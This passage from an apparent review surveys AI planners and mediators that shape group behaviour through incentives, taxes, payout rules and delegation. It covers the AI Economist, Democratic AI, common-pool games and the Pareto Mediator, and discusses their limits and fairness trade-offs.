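Since the shift appears in two such different models, it is probably a general feature of cheap incentives. It also makes a planner's spending a poor measure of its power. A planner that rarely pays or fines anyone may still determine what everyone does, because people act to avoid the penalties.

### The same method with a different goal

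The derivation of the update rule requires V to depend on the players' behaviour and not directly on the planner's own settings, but it doesn't require V to be good for the players. A designer can replace V with any other goal that meets this requirement, and the planner will push the players towards that goal instead, whether or not it benefits them.

Suppose the planner's goal is to maximize Column's points alone. The planner fines Row 2 points for defecting and never fines Column. As with a fine on every defector, Row now does better by cooperating, whatever Column does. Column's payoffs haven't changed, so Column defects. Row gets 0 points every round and Column gets 4, whereas each would get 1 without the planner. This arrangement is as stable as the one that gave both players 3 points, and the planner again never has to impose a fine, because Row never defects.

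Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, prove more general results about payments. Their planner can add to players' points but not take any away. The players are "no-regret" learners, whose average score in the long run is at least as good as any single fixed strategy would have given them. With an unlimited budget, the planner can produce any outcome by paying enough for it. With a fixed total budget, it must fail if the game goes on long enough. If the total budget can grow with the number of rounds, and the target is a Nash equilibrium in which each player takes one definite action, the planner can steer players to the target while the average payment per round shrinks towards zero. It pays a small bonus for the target action and compensates players when others depart from the target, so the target action becomes each player's best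 choice whatever the others do.

The planner using this method chooses the target. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria in Stag Hunt, so the theorem covers a planner that aims at either. Other targets are more expensive. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) shows that for some outcomes of two-player games the planner has to keep paying in every round, even if it can also choose what information to give the players. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example if the planner can only pay rewards, since each player needs at least a point per round to give up the gain from defecting. Cost therefore depends on whether the target is already an equilibrium, which has little to do with whether it is good for the players.

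Work from 2026 uses the same technique for different goals. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, a planner sets taxes and subsidies while it learns people's private preferences, and aims for the best result for the group.

In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a leader pays a group of followers to move them towards the outcome the leader prefers, at a reasonable cost. The paper's example is a ride-sharing platform that adjusts its offers to encourage frequent use or early booking. Passengers may like the discounts, but frequent use is the platform's aim. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), one AI system designs the instructions, feedback and tools that a second system uses to write strategies for social dilemmas. The first system revealed different kinds of information depending on which welfare objective the researchers gave it.

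### The AI Economist

Two-player games leave out most of what makes real policy difficult, such as trade, differences in skill and people who adapt to the rules. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) put these into a simulated economy and trained a planner to set income taxes. Four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Workers are better off with more coins and worse off with more work. Each simulation lasts ten tax years, and at the start of each year the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The simulation then divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner can see workers' incomes and trades but not their skills.

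This is a two-level learning problem. The workers learn how to do well under the current taxes, while the planner learns which taxes lead to a high score once the workers have adapted. Each side's learning changes the problem the other has to solve, which can make training unstable. Workers who face heavy taxes before they know how to earn anything may learn to stop working. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced labour costs gradually, then taxes, and had the workers practise under largely random tax rates before the planner began optimising those rates.

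The planner's main score was productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, rescaled to be 0 when one worker has everything. Raising equality from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore increases the score as long as output falls by less than a sixth. The score leaves out effort, although the workers' welfare depends on it. A tax that made everyone work much harder for a few more coins could raise the score and leave every worker worse off. Zheng and colleagues also trained planners on a second goal that does count effort, an average of the workers' welfare that gives more weight to those with low incomes.

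Zheng and colleagues compared the planner's taxes with having no taxes, a version of the US federal schedule, and a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez that derives tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people respond to taxes. In a simple economy where everyone makes one decision, the planner and the Saez formula gave nearly the same taxes, as expected, because the formula is optimal there. In the trading economy with an open map, the planner beat the Saez taxes on productivity times equality by 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. The gains on the welfare average were 8% with four workers and 2% with ten. They tuned the Saez formula to do as well as it could on each goal, so the comparisons were fair.

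The formula did worse because it assumes that one worker's response to a tax doesn't affect the others. In the simulation, a higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins reduced the earnings of the two least skilled workers, who never earned that much. The most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, so the price fell and the others earned less from selling them. Workers also cut their tax bills by earning a lot in some years and little in others. The planner's schedule did well despite this, but it was odd, with its highest rates on middle incomes and low rates on either side. Zheng and colleagues write that they can't explain such schedules intuitively, which would give taxpayers reason to object.

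The choice of goal also affected which existing tax system scored better. The Saez taxes always beat the US schedule on the welfare average, but often lost to it on productivity times equality. Zheng and colleagues list the designer's freedom to choose any goal as an advantage of their method. They also warn that someone could use a future version to increase inequality and hide the decision behind an AI system.

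They say their results aren't meant for real economies. One reason is the small number of workers. Another is that researchers wrote the formula for each simulated worker's welfare, so they could calculate it exactly and train the workers to pursue it, but no such formula exists for a real taxpayer. The simulation can show that a planner is good at raising a known score, but not that the score measures how people's lives are going.

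### Planners since 2025

Both systems are now several years old. Newer planners keep the two-level structure but use more elaborate simulated participants, or learn more about them.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the workers and the planner with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The 100 simulated workers had skills and backgrounds based on US census data, and short biographies, such as that of a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. Welfare was 93% higher under the planner's taxes than under US federal rates, and 114% higher under taxes found by using the Saez approach to search for better rates around the planner's schedule. These tuned Saez taxes beat the planner's in both of the paper's main comparisons, although the abstract describes the planner as improving on Saez solutions.

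Removing a penalty for dissatisfaction could account for much of the 93% gain. In that experiment, a language model judged whether each worker was satisfied with the taxes, and a dissatisfied worker lost welfare. Karten and colleagues set the penalty so that a mismatch of one tax bracket would halve a worker's welfare. The penalty depends on a language model's prediction of what an entrepreneur or a teacher would think.

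Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into the job, and the third had about 25% less welfare than the other two. Giving participants control over the planner didn't protect the minority, a familiar weakness of majority rule.

Other researchers have tried to make planners better at predicting how people will respond. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "social world model" that infers each participant's hidden traits, such as skills and preferences, from past behaviour and predicts how the group will react to a policy. The planner can then train on these predictions, so it needs fewer trials on the group itself. It outperformed the comparison methods at placing facilities for eight simulated residents, arranging four agents into teams,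 and setting taxes in the AI Economist's economy. On taxes, it matched the economic output achieved by a standard learning method and produced more equality.

Needing fewer trials would matter a great deal with real people, who would have to live through each bad policy the planner tried. But the simulated participants have traits that never change, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the traits their model infers can be hard to interpret. A person wrongly classed as highly skilled, and taxed accordingly, might have no way to discover or correct the mistake.

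*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates 50 people who share resources only with their neighbours in a network. Each person is at the centre of a local pool. Cooperators contribute to their own pool and their neighbours' pools, the pools grow, and the planner divides each one among its members. People tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. Anyone whose resources fall too low can't contribute, even if willing.

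Two obvious rules fail in this game. Dividing every pool equally lets defectors do as well as cooperators without contributing anything, and both cooperation and resources fall almost to zero. On three of the four kinds of network, the Gini coefficient also falls to nearly zero, because everyone is equally poor. Dividing pools in proportion to contributions keeps about half the population cooperating, but defectors run out of resources and can never return, and the Gini coefficient rises to about 0.65.

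The trained planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% in its training conditions, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3 on networks with a few highly connected people. Its score was the average level of resources, with no term for equality. Inequality stayed fairly low because poor people can't contribute, so leaving them poor reduces everyone's future resources. Under these rules, helping the poorest also raised the planner's score. It would have much less effect on the score in a game where the rich could keep the pools full by themselves.

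Training was unreliable without examples from hand-written rules. None of eight runs without them got cooperation above 90%, while seven of eight did with the full set of examples and training to imitate them. The planner was also trained only on episodes of 200 steps. When Oin and colleagues ran it for 20,000 steps on new networks, cooperation later declined on two of the four kinds and inequality rose sharply. A simpler rule that they derived from the planner's behaviour kept cooperation high on all four kinds of network, with about as little inequality as equal sharing would give if everyone cooperated. The rule is short enough for the people subject to it to read. It mixes equal shares, shares in proportion to contributions, and a share reserved for the person at the centre of the pool, with weights that depend on how many neighbours that person has and how rich the local group is.

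## Planners trained on human play and chosen by human votes

For the planners described so far, researchers chose both the motives of the simulated participants and the score the planner pursued. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried to get both from people instead. They trained a planner on models of how people actually play a game, and scored it by how many votes its rule would win against a rival rule. They call this method Democratic AI, and they think one advantage is that AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, no longer have to choose the goal themselves.

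### The investment game

Four players each receive an endowment of coins every round. One of them, the head player, gets 10 coins. The other three, the tail players, all get the same amount as each other, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. Each player privately decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a rule then divides it among the players. Koster and colleagues started with three rules, which they associate with different political philosophies:

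- Strict egalitarian: everyone gets an equal share.
- Libertarian: each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in.
- Liberal egalitarian: a player's share depends on the fraction of their endowment they put in, so 1 coin out of 2 counts as much as 5 out of 10.

Suppose the tail players have 2 coins each and put in everything, while the head player puts in 5 coins and keeps 5. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it like this:

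| Rule | Head player gets | Each tail player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a drawback. Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they contribute, so the game is a social dilemma, and people's contributions fell over the rounds. The libertarian rule removes the dilemma because players get back more than they contribute, but it leaves the tail players far behind. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, a head player who is much richer than the others loses by contributing. If each tail player has 2 coins and contributes both, the head player ends the round with 10 coins by keeping everything and only 6.4 by contributing everything. If each tail player has 6 coins and contributes them all, the head player ends with 11.2 by contributing everything. In an experiment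 with 756 people, head players contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer.

### Imitating people and winning their votes

A planner needs far more practice than human volunteers can give it. Koster and colleagues therefore built virtual players, models trained to imitate how people play, and went through four steps:

1. They collected 4,809 ten-round games that people had played under various rules and endowments.
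2. They trained a neural network to predict how many coins a player would contribute next, given what all four players had contributed and received so far.
3. They let the planner divide the fund in simulated games and adjusted it to win more of the virtual players' votes against a rival rule.
4. They tested the resulting rule on new people, whose games could then be used to repeat the process.

Virtual players also needed a way to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much they got from the fund relative to their endowment. Write R for a player's payout divided by their endowment, added up over ten rounds. A virtual player prefers rule A to rule B with probability

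p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (R under A − R under B)))

If rule A pays a player one endowment more in total than rule B, the player votes for A about 80% of the time. One extra coin adds 0.5 to R for a player with 2 coins a round but only 0.1 for a player with 10, so it counts five times as much towards the poorer player's vote. The formula also ignores the coins that players kept. Counting votes is thus a welfare function with its own weights, which Koster and colleagues took from people's behaviour rather than from a theory of justice.

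To choose an opponent for the planner, they blended the three rules into a larger family and held a tournament among virtual players. The liberal egalitarian rule won, so they trained the planner against it. They gave the planner no memory so that its rule would be simple enough to describe. Its inputs are the current round's endowments and contributions, and it treats players alike whichever seat they occupy.

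### The results

In the main tests, each group played ten rounds with equal shares, then ten rounds under each of two rules, and then voted between the two. Nobody explained the rules, so players had to learn them from experience. A rule's share of the votes became the probability that the group would play its last four paid rounds under it, so nobody had a reason to vote against their own preference.

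Among 2,508 people, the planner's rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. A further 736 people compared it with the rule of a second planner, trained on "rational" virtual players, and 57.2% preferred the first. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), gives the planner's share of the vote by the tail players' endowment:

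| Tail endowment | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against rational-player planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 coins | 56.8% | 62.1% | 43.5% | 55.4% |
| 4 coins | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| 6 coins | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 66.7% |
| 8 coins | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% | 64.5% |
| 10 coins | 70.7% | 59.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

The lead over the liberal egalitarian rule, the planner's strongest rival, came mostly from groups in which everyone had 10 coins. In the two most unequal conditions combined, the planner's rule got 47.4% of the votes, which Koster and colleagues describe as no reliable difference. In the most unequal condition alone, it lost with 43.5%, its worst result against this rival, although the simulation with virtual players had predicted a narrow win there with 51.3%. The published significance test was one-tailed, so it could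 detect a lead for the planner but not a deficit.

The rule the planner learned resembles the liberal egalitarian one, since it pays people according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute. The main difference is that anyone who contributes less than about half of their endowment gets almost nothing back. This penalises free riders, rich or poor, while still moving money from the head player to the tail players. Players rated it more transparent and predictable than the strict egalitarian rule, which is surprising because equal shares are so simple.

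### Why the planner trained on rational players failed

A designer doesn't need data on how people play if they simply learn to maximise their own coins. Koster and colleagues tested this by training the second planner on virtual players that were given the exact rule and adjusted their contributions each round to earn more. These players still voted by the formula taken from human data, so the two planners' training differed only in how the virtual players contributed.

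With unequal endowments, the second planner learned to neglect the head player and pay the three tail players. This favoured three of the four voters, but human head players quickly stopped contributing. When the tail players have 2 coins each, the head player holds 10 of the group's 16 coins. Without the head player's contribution, the fund can't exceed 9.6 coins, or 3.2 for each tail player, compared with 6.4 each if all four contribute everything and share equally. The rule made the group poorer, including the tail players. With equal endowments, the two planners did about equally well, so the human data mattered only when the players started out unequal.

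Koster and colleagues also compared the planner with human referees. They trained 61 former players for up to an hour on virtual players and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Another 244 people then played one game under a human referee and one under the planner, in groups where the tail players had 4 coins. The planner won 62.4% of the votes according to the published paper, or 63.3% according to the preprint. The referees responded less than the planner to what people contributed, and gave too little to tail players who put in most of their few coins. They had far less practice than the planner but, unlike the planner, could remember how each player had behaved in earlier rounds.

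### What the votes can and can't establish

A vote of this kind is better evidence than an opinion poll because the voters had played under both rules, with money at stake, and could expect to play under the winning rule for a while. Some may have found that a rule they would have liked from a description worked badly in practice.

Koster and colleagues conclude that players voted mostly, though not exclusively, out of self-interest, so a vote for a rule doesn't show that the voter found it fair. In a questionnaire after the vote, players' answers about which referee would make them personally better off predicted their votes far more strongly than their answers about fairness or the good of the group. Players also knew whether they were the head or a tail when they voted. Asking them before assigning the endowments would have come closer to Harsanyi's and Rawls's test of what people would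 choose without knowing their own place. The winning rule got 54.5% of the votes, so nearly half the voters preferred the other one.

The result also depends on who votes. Every unequal group had one rich player and three poorer ones, because Koster and colleagues wanted to match real income distributions. They acknowledge that the method could favour a majority at a minority's expense (the "tyranny of the majority"), but consider this less acute here because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. The rich player could also defend against it by withholding money the others needed. A planner trained on groups of three rich players and one poor one would have been rewarded little for protecting the poor player, who would have had one vote and hardly any coins to withhold.

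As a possible remedy, the preprint suggests adding terms to the planner's score to protect particular groups, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments. It mentions both strict limits and softer incentives, but neither recommends nor opposes them. This could work, but somebody would have to decide which groups to protect and how much of the majority's preference to give up for them. The designer would again be choosing the goal, which is the burden that Democratic AI was supposed to remove.

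Koster and colleagues reject the idea that their results support "AI government", in which machines make policy without human intervention. They describe their method as a way of developing proposals and "not a recipe for deploying AI in the public sphere". Elected representatives would still decide whether to adopt a proposal. Their experiments do not show whether people would accept the same rule if they knew a machine had designed it.

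### When a new rule changes how people play

The virtual players learned from games played under other rules, so their behavior under the planner's rules was only a guess. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a general paradox of the method, because a designer needs good models of people to find a good rule, but needs people to play under that rule to build the models.

In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) alternated between collecting data from people and improving the rule. They began with a random rule for the same investment game. Groups of four played two games under identical copies of this rule and voted for the game they preferred. The two games differed only through chance differences in play, but the votes still showed what kinds of outcome people liked. The researchers then updated their virtual players, improved the rule by having it compete for votes against copies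 of itself, and recruited new people. They ran this cycle seven times, with 1,656 participants in all.

Human players' behaviour changed along with the rule. Virtual players trained on the first two batches of games predicted contributions in the fourth batch with an error 23% higher than those trained on all four. The final rule was similar to the one from Democratic AI, but finding it needed only about a quarter as many games and no rival rule. The final rule won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

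This method gives the designer one less choice to make, but while the planner improves, people have to live under rules that are random or come from a half-trained planner. This does little harm when a few coins are at stake, but Balaguer and colleagues write that their method is suitable only where such exploration is safe, which excludes most policies anyone would want to improve.

### A shared pool that can run out

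In the investment game, players get new coins every round, whatever they did in the last one. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a harder problem, where a group can permanently use up its resource. Four players share a pool of 200 units. Each round, a planner hands out units from the pool, and each player chooses how many to keep as earnings and how many to return. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200 and never recovers from zero.

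If everyone keeps two sevenths of what they receive, about 29%, the pool's growth exactly replaces what they keep. A group that did this from the start with the full pool would earn about 57 units a round, or nearly 2,300 over 40 rounds, compared with 200 for a group that kept everything in the first round. But each player can earn more by keeping more while the others maintain the pool.

The planner's score was the players' total earnings, with no votes involved. Koster and colleagues again trained it on virtual players, built this time from 537 human games, and gave it a memory. They then compared it with three simple rules in 160 groups, 40 for each rule and 40 for the planner:

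- Equal division let people live off the others. Only 5% of games reached round 40 with all four players still receiving units.
- Dividing the pool in proportion to what each player had last returned kept 60% of games going, but never with all four players. Anyone who returned nothing once got nothing from then on and so had nothing to return.
- An even mixture of the two kept all four players in 30% of games.
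- The planner kept 65% of games going, more than half of them with all four players. Total earnings were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule, and the Gini coefficient was just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4.

When the pool was low, the planner gave little or nothing to people who failed to return units, usually for only one to five rounds. It then made them a generous offer, which gave them something to return. When the pool was fuller, it shared more equally. Its score didn't include equality, but equality helped because players without units can't replenish the pool, as in the simulated network game of Oin and colleagues.

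Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates the planner. It mixes equal and proportional shares, with a weight of (pool / 200)^22 on equal shares. Everyone gets the same share when the pool is full at 200 units, but the weight on equal shares falls to about a third at 190 units and a tenth at 180. In a second experiment, with 40 groups per condition, this rule produced about the same earnings as the planner and less inequality. They then retrained the planner on more data and repeated the comparison with 80 groups each. The new planner produced higher earnings than the simple rule, but the rule again produced less inequality.

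The players preferred the simple rule. They found it fairer and easier to understand, thought it did more to encourage cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. Their preference is hard to interpret because Koster and colleagues had explained the simple rule to the players but told those under the planner only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Some players may have been rating the explanation rather than the rule itself. Even so, the designers had to ask the players to learn that a planner that maximised the group's money didn't produce the arrangement its members liked best.

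A fourth experiment had 80 groups each play three games in a row to test whether the gains would fade once people got used to the planner. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained planner and fell under the proportional rule, even though players under that rule had detailed instructions on how to keep the pool going.

The planner's results are strong, but it faced limited competition. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities often manage shared resources themselves, and Koster and colleagues cite experiments in which people cooperate more once they can talk, punish free riders or vote to exclude them. Their own players could do none of this. The experiments therefore show that a planner can outdo simple rules among strangers who can't organise, but not whether it would outdo the same people if they could talk to each other.

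### Recommending who should interact with whom

A planner can also change who interacts with whom, rather than changing payoffs. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) put groups of 16 people in a network. In each of 15 rounds, a player either cooperates with all their neighbours or defects. Cooperating costs 5 cents of game money per neighbour and gives each neighbour 10 cents. After each round, the planner recommends making or breaking links, and the players involved can accept or refuse.

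McKee and colleagues trained the planner on simple simulated players. Formulas fitted to human data set each one's chance of cooperating, based partly on how many of its neighbours cooperated. They then compared the planner with three alternatives. About 70% of people cooperated in the first round, and these were the rates in the last:

| Condition | Groups | Final cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
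| Links never change | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Separating defectors from cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Earlier researchers had mostly recommended separating cooperators from defectors, so that defectors lose the benefits of other people's cooperation. The trained planner almost always recommended linking cooperators to each other and breaking links between defectors, but it also connected many defectors to cooperators, especially in the early rounds. Defectors ended up at the edge of the network with a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators.

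Three follow-up experiments help to explain why this worked. McKee and colleagues wrote a simple set of rules based on the planner's behaviour, with a probability for each recommendation. The chance of recommending that a cooperator and a defector break their link was 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, these rules did about as well as the trained planner. A second version produced a similar number of links but ignored who had cooperated, and cooperation fell. It fell even faster under a third version, which linked as many people as possible. These results suggest that the planner's success depended on which people it connected as well as how many.

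Self-interest doesn't explain why people cooperated under the planner. A defector gets 10 cents from each cooperating neighbour, while a cooperator nets 5, so a defector can earn as much with half as many cooperating neighbours. Under the planner, defectors never earned less on average than cooperators. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness or a wish to conform may have led people to cooperate anyway.

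This also means that some people lost money for the group's benefit. A cooperator loses 5 cents a round on every link to a defector, and the planner recommended many such links. Inequality stayed low overall and people could refuse recommendations, but a person who accepts one without knowing the planner's strategy hasn't agreed to subsidise somebody else's improvement. McKee and colleagues regard the right to refuse as protecting participants, propose letting people opt out of the planner altogether, and ask who should direct and fund such systems.

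### Preferences, diverse groups and safety

In their 2025 review, Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on these experiments, describe modelling people as an unsolved problem. A designer can train a model to imitate people's behaviour, or try to infer what people want and assume that they pursue it. Both approaches can fail badly in situations unlike the training data. Imitation misses sudden shifts in which many people change together, as when enough people own telephones that everyone else wants one. Inferring people's aims is difficult when they rarely do the things that would reveal them. Success in simulation can also fail to carry over to real people. Tacchetti and colleagues note that an early version of the AI Economist study included human volunteers, with equivocal results.

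Participants might also deliberately try to defeat a planner. Tacchetti and colleagues think it may well be possible to train a player that seriously disrupts a planner like the one in Democratic AI, and nothing in the training guarantees that the planner would withstand such a player. None of the experiments above tested this. Their participants were online volunteers playing for a few pounds or dollars, so they had little reason to spend time looking for weaknesses.

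The review is more cautious about diverse groups than the 2022 paper was. It identifies both majority rule and recruiting voters through a crowdsourcing platform as risks to minorities. Tacchetti and colleagues recommend choosing stakeholders carefully, developing better voting rules and using machine learning to help select representative panels by lot. They also want the resulting policies to be understandable, which may require a less powerful planner. They warn that opaque systems for shaping social networks could have side effects like the polarisation seen on social media.

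Tacchetti and colleagues consider the field largely at the proof-of-concept stage, and report that its practitioners don't think machine-designed policies are ready for real use, particularly on wealth redistribution or public health. They also call training on votes "only a limited version of democracy", because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. Voters can choose between two rules, but they can't propose a third or persuade each other. Tacchetti and colleagues hope that language models will help people find agreement by talking as well as by voting.

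## Mediators that act for people who delegate to them

The planners described so far change players' payoffs or connections but leave every choice to the players. A mediator can instead choose for anyone who delegates to it. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) proposed the version of this idea that later researchers have built on. Their mediator is a reliable third party that follows rules fixed in advance and can ask players for the right to play on their behalf. Players can always refuse and play the game themselves.

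### A fair mediator

Suppose a mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma follows two rules that both players know. If both delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. Each player now has three options:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
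| **Row delegates** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Column cooperates or defects, delegating gives Row the same points as defecting, because the mediator defects for a player who delegates alone. If Column delegates, Row gets 3 points by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. For either player, delegating is therefore never worse than cooperating or defecting, and it is better when the other player delegates too.

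The mediator gives both players the kind of commitment that Dafoe and colleagues describe, since each in effect agrees to cooperate only if the other does. Neither has to trust the other, but both have to trust the mediator to follow its rules. The mediator also has to act for the players, not just advise them. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* studies optional mediators, which recommend actions to the players who use them. Advice can help people coordinate, but a player advised to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma still gains a point by defecting.

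Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium with the mediator, because Row gains nothing by delegating if Column is sure to defect. Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in a stronger kind of stability, in which no group of players can gain by changing their strategies together. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz studied mediators that choose routes for players who delegate to them, as the navigation app does for its drivers. They proved that some of these mediators can make fair and efficient outcomes stable in this stronger sense.

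### A biased mediator that both players accept

Now suppose the mediator still defects for a lone delegator, but when both players delegate, it always cooperates for Column and defects for Row 60% of the time. Row then averages 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6 points, and Column averages 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

Column still does better by delegating, because if Column refuses while Row delegates, the mediator defects for Row and Column gets at most 1 point. The mediator therefore meets the participation constraint for both players and is a Pareto improvement on mutual defection. But compared with the fair mediator, Column's score falls from 3 to 1.2 and the total from 6 to 4.8.

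If the mediator defects for Row with probability x, Row gets 3 + x and Column gets 3 − 3x, so Column loses three points for every point Row gains. The designer can raise x to just under two thirds before Column refuses. At x = 0.6, the players have no reason to leave as a pair either, because any arrangement that gives Column more than 1.2 gives Row less than 3.6. High enrolment in such a system would show that people expect to do better inside it than outside, but it would give very little evidence about whether they get a fair share of what their cooperation produces.

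### Learning to win consent

A designer can write the rules for a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma by hand, but in longer games nobody may know the best rules. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) therefore trained a mediator by reinforcement learning alongside the agents that could delegate to it. Their simplest version maximises the sum of the delegators' payoffs, regardless of whether anyone will want to delegate. It learned the fair mediator's rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both agents delegated about 96% of the time.

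The mediator failed in a game where the second player can make a sacrifice. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives each 1, but if the second player makes the sacrifice, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. The mediator usually chose the sacrifice because its total of 5 points is higher than the 4 from mutual cooperation. The second player stopped delegating, and both players went back to defecting.

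Ivanov and colleagues then added a participation constraint, which they call incentive compatibility. When the mediator acts for agent i, it now maximises

Σⱼ Vⱼ + λᵢVᵢ

where Vⱼ is delegator j's expected future payoff and the sum covers all delegators. The weight λᵢ rises when agent i would do better by refusing, and falls when it would do worse. The mediator thus pays more attention to an agent that has a reason to leave.

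With this constraint, both agents delegated more than 98% of the time. The mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%, which gives the first player about 3.2 points and the second about 1.2. This is close to the split under the biased mediator, although here it was an unintended result of maximising the sum while giving the second player just enough to keep delegating. The total was about 4.35 points, more than the 4 from mutual cooperation, so a utilitarian would prefer this result and a follower of maximin would not. Ivanov and colleagues call their mediator fair because delegators expect at least what they would get alone, but that standard allows one player to take nearly all the gains.

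The simplest mediator also had trouble with free riders. In a three-player game, each player can contribute one unit to a fund, which is doubled and split equally among all three. If everyone contributes, each gains 1. If the mediator contributes for two delegators and the third player stays out and contributes nothing, the delegators gain 1/3 each and the third player gains 4/3, which is more than the 1 from joining them.

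Ivanov and colleagues dealt with this by adding a second constraint, that an agent outside the group shouldn't do better than it would by joining. The best solution is for the mediator to contribute with probability 0.75 when only two players delegate. This lowers the outsider's expected gain from 4/3 to 1, the same as from joining, and each delegator's from 1/3 to 1/4. The trained mediator learned a probability of 0.77. With ten players, agents delegated 96% of the time with both constraints in place, compared with 16% under the simplest mediator.

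When some agents refuse to delegate, the mediator makes those who do delegate cooperate less. Ivanov and colleagues stress that this doesn't punish outsiders, yet they also describe the policy learned in larger groups as one that punishes free riding. Either way, it makes refusing less attractive and leaves the remaining delegators somewhat worse off. That is easy to defend when the refuser is living off other people's contributions, but it would be much harder to defend if they had refused because the mediator treated them badly.

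The length of the commitment also affects how much agents gain and how the gains are divided. Ivanov and colleagues tested a game with two rounds. In the first round, cooperation takes 1 point from the first agent and gives the second agent 4. In the second round, it gives both agents 2. Mutual defection gives nothing in either round. When agents could choose whether to delegate in each round, the first agent refused in round one and delegated in round two, so each agent got 2 points. When they had to delegate for both rounds or neither, both delegated, and the first agent got 1 point while the second got 6. The longer commitment raised the total from 4 to 7 but halved the first agent's score. That agent still accepted because it would have got nothing by refusing.

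### The Pareto Mediator

The fair mediator relies on a threat to defect against anyone who refuses to delegate. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a general version called the Punishing Mediator. It does what is best for the group if everyone delegates, but if anyone refuses, it uses the delegators to make the refusers as badly off as possible. For example, if one diner won't let a booking platform choose a restaurant, the platform sends everyone else to that diner's restaurant so that there aren't enough tables.

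If everyone is certain that everyone else will delegate, nobody has to carry out the punishment, but agents that are still learning lack that certainty. If ten players each delegate 90% of the time, independently, all ten delegate in only 35% of rounds. In the other 65%, the mediator uses the delegators' moves to punish those who didn't delegate, which often lowers the delegators' own payoffs. They learn that delegating leads to low payoffs and stop, which makes full delegation even less likely.

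McAleer and colleagues designed the Pareto Mediator to be safer to join. It works as follows:

1. Each player submits an action and says whether they want to delegate.
2. The mediator works out what each player would get if everyone's submitted action went ahead.
3. If at least two players delegate, it looks for new actions for them, while leaving everyone else's actions alone.
4. It chooses the actions that give the delegators the highest total, provided that none of them gets less than in step 2.

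Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit "defect" and delegate. Their submitted actions would give them 1 point each, so the mediator can switch both to cooperation and give them 3 each. If Row submits "defect" and Column submits "cooperate", Row would get 4 points, and the mediator can't change anything without making Row worse off. Both players therefore do best by submitting "defect" and delegating, and they end up cooperating.

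McAleer and colleagues proved that delegating is never worse than taking the same action alone in a two-player game. This guarantee doesn't extend to larger groups. In the three-player fund, suppose everyone's submitted action is to contribute nothing. If all three delegate, the mediator contributes for all of them and each gains 1. If one refuses, the mediator still contributes for the other two, because they each gain 1/3 instead of nothing. The refuser gains 4/3, which is more than delegating would bring, and the mediator can't deter this free riding without punishment. Its promise also covers only delegators, so it may make a refuser worse off if doing so raises the delegators' total.

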